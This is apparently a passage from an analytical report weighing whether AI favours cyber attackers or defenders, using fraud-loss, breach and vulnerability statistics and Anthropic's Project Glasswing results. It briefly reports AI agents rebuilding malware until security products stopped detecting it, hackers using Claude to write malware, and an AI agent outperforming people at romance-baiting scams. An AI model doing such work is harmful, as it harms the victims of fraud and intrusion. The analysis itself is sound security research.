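Nobody knows where computer security currently sits on a curve like the one in the table. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. Without knowing what attackers spend, an analyst can't tell whether more spending will help or hurt them.

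Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 other claims about its character, then considered how AI might change each one. He listed 44 likely effects, which he called preliminary and uncertain, and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense. One of the nine defensive arguments is that there are more defenders than attackers, which is close to what a usage ratio above 1 would show. The other arguments concern things that a usage count doesn't measure, such as an attacker's freedom to choose the target and the time. The same improvement in AI could also make a large bank safer and a small organisation without security staff less safe.

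Spending on defence is part of the harm too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, because peace is cheap to maintain. They are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because both states spend heavily on arms and any war is large. When attackers have a strong advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and less costly.

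This pattern among states may not hold for scammers and their victims, but defending against scams also has a cost. If people make 15 million scam checks a month and each takes two minutes, they spend 500,000 hours on them. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $10 million, which would reduce the $135 million saving in the break-even example by about 7%.

### Scam checks as a response to scams

More scams lead people to check more messages. Whether this raises or lowers the usage ratio depends on why there are more scams.

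This example starts from the earlier guess that people receive 3 billion scam messages a month and check one in 200 of them with ChatGPT. In it, 5 million malicious uses of ChatGPT each lead to 200 scam messages, for a total of 1 billion. Scammers send the other 2 billion without ChatGPT.

| Change | Malicious uses | Scam messages | Scam checks | Usage ratio | Unchecked scam messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
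| None | 5 million | 3 billion | 15 million | 3 | 2.985 billion |
| Twice as many malicious uses | 10 million | 4 billion | 20 million | 2 | 3.98 billion |
| Twice as many messages per malicious use | 5 million | 4 billion | 20 million | 4 | 3.98 billion |
| Twice as many scams sent without ChatGPT | 5 million | 5 billion | 25 million | 5 | 4.975 billion |
| People check twice as often | 5 million | 3 billion | 30 million | 6 | 2.97 billion |

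The ratio rises in the last three rows, but only the last rise happens because people are protecting themselves better. In the third row, scammers have automated their work and reach more people with the same number of requests. In the fourth, they may have moved to other companies' models. A company that saw its ratio rise from 3 to 4 or 5 might report this as good news while people were receiving a third or even two-thirds more scams.

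To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know what share of scam messages people check, which requires a count of the scam messages they receive. Phone companies and email providers could supply part of that count. Without it, the analyst can use timing as evidence. A rise in checks just after a campaign to promote scam checking probably reflects a change in habits, while a sudden rise in questions about one fake toll notice probably means that more of those notices are being sent.

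If thousands of people ask about the same new message in one day, the provider can warn phone companies, which can then block it for people who would never have asked. Each check would then help protect many people, so *b* would be higher than the benefit to the person asking.

Protection can also increase malicious use. Lohn's list includes the claim that successful defence doesn't discourage attackers, and Anthropic's September report describes an example. The Russian-speaking spies had AI agents monitor whether security products detected their malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Each detection led to more malicious requests, so a better security product could lower the usage ratio even while stopping more attacks.

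## Loss, breach and vulnerability statistics

If AI changes how much harm people suffer, the change should eventually appear in how much they lose to fraud, how often attackers break into organisations and which software flaws attackers exploit. Governments and companies publish statistics on all three. These statistics record what happened to victims, so they also cover attackers who use open-weight models and leave no usage log. But they combine the effect of AI with everything else that changed in the same year.

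### What Americans report losing to fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from victims through a website. Its analysts classify complaints by type of crime and adjust the stated losses. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, runs a separate database called Consumer Sentinel. The database received about 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because a victim can complain to both agencies and the FTC also takes in reports from other parts of government.

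Many victims tell neither agency. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts true losses at about seven times the FBI's total and estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The AI estimate is probably not separate evidence, because it is also about seven times the FBI's own figure for AI-related losses, $893 million. The federation seems to have applied one multiplier to all losses, although victims of AI-assisted fraud may report it more or less often than other victims do.

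The $893 million comes from complaints that the FBI tagged because they referred to AI. The FBI did not use this tag in 2023 or 2024. In 2025 the tag covered 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses with the AI tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
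| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

These shares probably reflect what victims can notice more than what criminals use. A victim may recognise a faked video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but an AI-written email from a supposed chief executive looks like any other email. Ransomware victims can't see how the attacker wrote the program, though two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned hackers had used Claude to write malware.

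The tag can also include scams that didn't use AI. Someone who invested in a fake "AI trading" platform would mention AI even if the scammers hadn't used it.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right for the amount of fraud involving AI, but AI may have added less harm than that, because the tag records only whether AI was involved, not how much it increased the losses.

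### Why fraud losses rise

The FBI's yearly totals show how little a trend reveals about AI.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In percentage terms, losses grew fastest before most scammers had a capable chatbot. They rose 64% in 2021, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. AI may still have added to later losses, since growth might have slowed further without it, and the two largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025. But because losses grew faster in 2021 without widely available chatbots, the 26% rise in 2025 is not enough on its own to show that AI caused it.

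Changes in reporting alone can move the totals. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC stayed about the same, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses rose by 25%. About 41% more people therefore reported a loss, and their average loss fell by about 11%. These totals could reflect scams becoming more convincing that year, or fewer people bothering to report when they had lost nothing.

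The set of organisations that send in reports also changes. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) announced that the network added 32 member agencies and 70 data sources in 2025. New sources can raise the total even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

A few large losses also have a big effect on the total. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributed part of the rise in losses to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more.

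Payment systems matter because scammers need a way to collect money. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, which victims can rarely get back. Scammers can also reach more people now that more of them socialise and invest online. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

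Policing can lower losses at the same time as AI raises them. In the FBI's Operation Level Up, agents look for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency scams and warn them. SecureWorld reports that in 2025 they warned 3,780 people and prevented an estimated $225.8 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person. Of those people, 78% hadn't known they were being scammed, so they probably wouldn't have thought to use a scam checker.

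### Breaches and the people who cause them

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of break-ins using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. A breach is a confirmed case of someone obtaining data without permission.

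Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This made flaws the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, which fell from 22% to 13%. The password figure would have been 16% if Verizon had not added a new category.

The study's record number of breaches doesn't show that breaches became more common, because Verizon had more contributors than before and collected more cases in bulk from publicly known extortion and spying campaigns. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it and a contributor learns of it. Attacks stopped by a defensive tool never appear, so the study can't be used to count the attacks AI prevented.

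Official figures omit some costs even when victims report attacks. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If 31% of the 3,611 ransomware victims who complained to the FBI had each paid that amount, the ransoms alone would total about $157 million. The FBI's total for ransomware losses is $32 million, which excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. Verizon lists a 2025 ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that caused £1.9 billion in damage.

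Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. According to the methods appendix of the study itself, however, the data can show correlations but not causes, so they cannot establish whether AI explains the rise in exploited flaws.

A victim usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so Verizon used data from Anthropic on 793 banned hackers. Most or all of them probably also appear in the later study of 832 accounts. When these users asked Claude for help getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet phishing started 16% of breaches in both years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing succeed more often against organisations, but notes that its data exclude fraud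 against individuals.

This is a reasonable suggestion but a weak test, because phishing's share of breaches can stay the same while the number of phishing breaches grows. If exploited flaws had risen from 20% to 31% of breaches while every other kind of breach stayed constant in number, phishing's share would have fallen from 16% to about 14%. A steady 16% is therefore compatible with more successful phishing.

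Slower patching could also explain much of the rise in exploited flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had 16 catalogued flaws to fix, up from 11.

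Defenders fixed 63.7 million instances of these flaws (an instance is one flaw on one system) before CISA had listed them, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%. A count of fixes alone would have shown an improvement even though defenders fell behind.

### Flaws that attackers exploit first

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its developer has a fix. The closest figure in Verizon's study is for flaws exploited before public disclosure, which made up 29% of catalogued flaws in 2025. The two measures differ slightly, since a developer can disclose a flaw before fixing it or prepare a fix before disclosing it.

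A flaw enters the count only after someone detects an attack that uses it. Careful spies may use a zero-day for years undetected, and better monitoring raises the count even if attackers do nothing new. AI's role in an attack is even harder to identify. Google's researchers once inferred from the style of some attack code that a model had helped to write it, but that clue is missing if the attacker tidies up the code, or if a model found the flaw and a person wrote the code.

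Attackers make heavy use of older flaws, although zero-days get the most attention. Verizon examined 991 catalogued flaws with detectable attacks over the past year. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of them almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. Discovering these older flaws did not require a powerful model, and organisations had had about two years to fix them.

### What Project Glasswing found

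The largest published defensive results come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

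Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000 flaws because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install fixes. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that readers are left to trust the company. He also objects that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

Anthropic publishes more about its own scans of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2.

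| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows don't form a single sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. It also had yet to report many confirmed flaws because it lacked the staff.

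The reviewers confirmed 94% of the automated tool's findings that they examined. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports repeated others.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared an earlier version of these totals with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. He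 also found 18 flaws that Claude had identified correctly but someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those reports added nothing.

Patching has fallen further behind since the spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By November 2, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace of those five months, about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and some minor flaws may not be worth fixing.

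### From a flaw found to harm prevented

Finding a flaw prevents harm only if the flaw is real, a maintainer fixes it, users install the fix and an attacker would otherwise have exploited it. Suppose Anthropic reports 1,000 flaws and maintainers patch 12% of them, the share they had patched by November. Suppose also, for illustration, that users install each patch on 91% of affected systems and that attackers would otherwise have exploited one in 50 of the patched flaws. The 1,000 reports would then have prevented the equivalent of about two exploited flaws.

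Even two flaws could matter a great deal. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user's browser. Maintainers have since patched it.

One in 50 may be too high. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had only 1,526 entries in February 2026, while Claude produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws in a year. The catalogue misses some exploited flaws, but attackers clearly ignore most flaws, so a tool that finds thousands more may mostly find ones that would never have caused harm.

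The table shows why a usage ratio for software, the flaws that defenders find divided by the flaws that attackers exploit, wouldn't measure the balance between offense and defense.

| Event | Flaws found by defenders | Flaws known to be exploited | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix a flaw that attackers would have ignored | +1 | No change | No change |
| Defenders fix a flaw that attackers were about to exploit | +1 | No change | Falls |
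| Defenders publish a fix, and attackers learn the flaw from it | +1 | +1 | Rises |
| Investigators discover an attack that ended last year | No change | +1 | No change |
| Attackers exploit a catalogued flaw against 1,000 more victims | No change | No change | Rises |

In the first two rows, the counts change in the same way, although only one of the two events prevents harm. In the last row, attackers do serious damage but neither count changes. The counts also overlap, because a single flaw can appear in both.

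Some protective uses save money more directly. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank knows how much money it kept, but not whether its ordinary checks would have caught the transfer anyway.

### Comparisons that could isolate AI's effect

Simple comparisons between organisations that use defensive AI and those that don't are hard to interpret. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found that breach costs were $1.93 million lower at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security than at those that didn't. The extensive users may also have had bigger budgets and better staff, and IBM sells AI and automation tools for security.

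Another problem is that all 602 organisations IBM studied had suffered a breach, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. If AI prevented every small breach and no large ones, the average cost of the remaining breaches would rise, and AI would look harmful even though it had reduced total losses.

**Staggered access** allows a better comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI admit defenders to their most capable security models in stages, so researchers could compare organisations admitted early with those admitted later, before and after the first group gets access. Suppose successful attacks per 100 organisations fall from 10 to 9 in the early group and rise from 10 to 13 in the later group. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, access prevented four successful attacks per 100 organisations in the early group.

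That assumption is doubtful for Glasswing, whose partners were chosen for the importance of their software. A company with more qualified applicants than places could admit them in random order, which would solve this problem with little effort. Displacement would still be a problem. If one of the later group's 13 attacks came from criminals the early group had driven away, access prevented only three attacks per 100 in the early group and moved one to the later group. Fixes can also reach both groups, which would make the estimate too low.

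**Service outages** are too short to show an AI tool's net effect on losses, even though they take the tool away from attackers and defenders at once. Americans report an average of about $2.4 million in losses to the FBI every hour, or $14 million in six hours. If a chatbot were responsible for a net 5% of that, a six-hour outage would change losses by about $700,000, and a single large loss could hide a change of that size. Scams also take weeks, and attackers can switch to another model. Researchers would do better to measure something immediate, such as the number of scam texts that phone companies block each hour.

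**National blocks** last longer. People in Italy had no official access to ChatGPT for most of April 2023, so they couldn't use it to check a suspicious message, but a scammer in Cambodia could still have used it to write one to them. A block where the victims live mostly measures the benefit of protective use, while a block where the scammers live mostly measures the harm of malicious use. Users who get around the block make both effects look smaller.

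**Model releases** reach everyone at about the same time, so researchers need a comparison group that gains less from the new model, such as speakers of another language. If a release greatly improved a model's Finnish but barely changed its English, researchers could compare losses to text-based scams in Finland with losses to such scams in Britain, and with losses in Finland to crimes that need no writing, such as bank card theft. A jump only in Finnish text scams would be good evidence that the model caused it. However, people adopt new models gradually, and the same release would also give Finns a better tool for checking whether a message is a scam.

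IBM's and Verizon's figures do not come from any of these designs. Every design also needs data on losses by date and place, which banks hold in much more detail than the FBI publishes.

### The best case for each side

The best evidence for expecting defence to gain comes from organisations that fix their own code. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one release of its browser, which normally updates itself. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's paid tool for scanning and repairing code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. These repairs help defenders because each one is permanent and attackers have to keep finding new flaws.

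Attackers also seem to be using AI mainly in ways that defenders already know how to detect. The typical technique that hackers asked about before Anthropic banned them already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare. Most of the flaws that attackers exploit daily are old and fixable, so defenders could prevent many attacks by using AI to test and install existing patches faster. Victims also seem to be coping better, since 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data refused to pay and the median payment fell.

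The argument that AI favours attackers starts from the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. In every year that Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of catalogued flaws were still open a week after organisations detected them, despite years of investment in doing better. If organisations can't patch much faster than this, finding more flaws adds to the backlog. Anthropic warns of new risks during the period when AI finds flaws quickly but people patch them slowly. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models on computer security, so attackers may soon be able to find many of the same flaws with a model that has no safeguards, before maintainers have worked through the reports.

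Verizon's reassuring findings about attackers also predate Mythos Preview. Its breach data end in October 2025 and Anthropic's data on hackers end in February 2026, so neither dataset covers attackers' use of the newest models.

The case that AI helps attackers more than defenders is even stronger for fraud, which nobody can patch. Losses kept rising through 2025 even as millions of people used chatbots to check for scams. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which depends on weeks of friendly conversation, rose by 48% in a year. In the romance-baiting experiment, an AI agent outperformed trained people at this kind of work.
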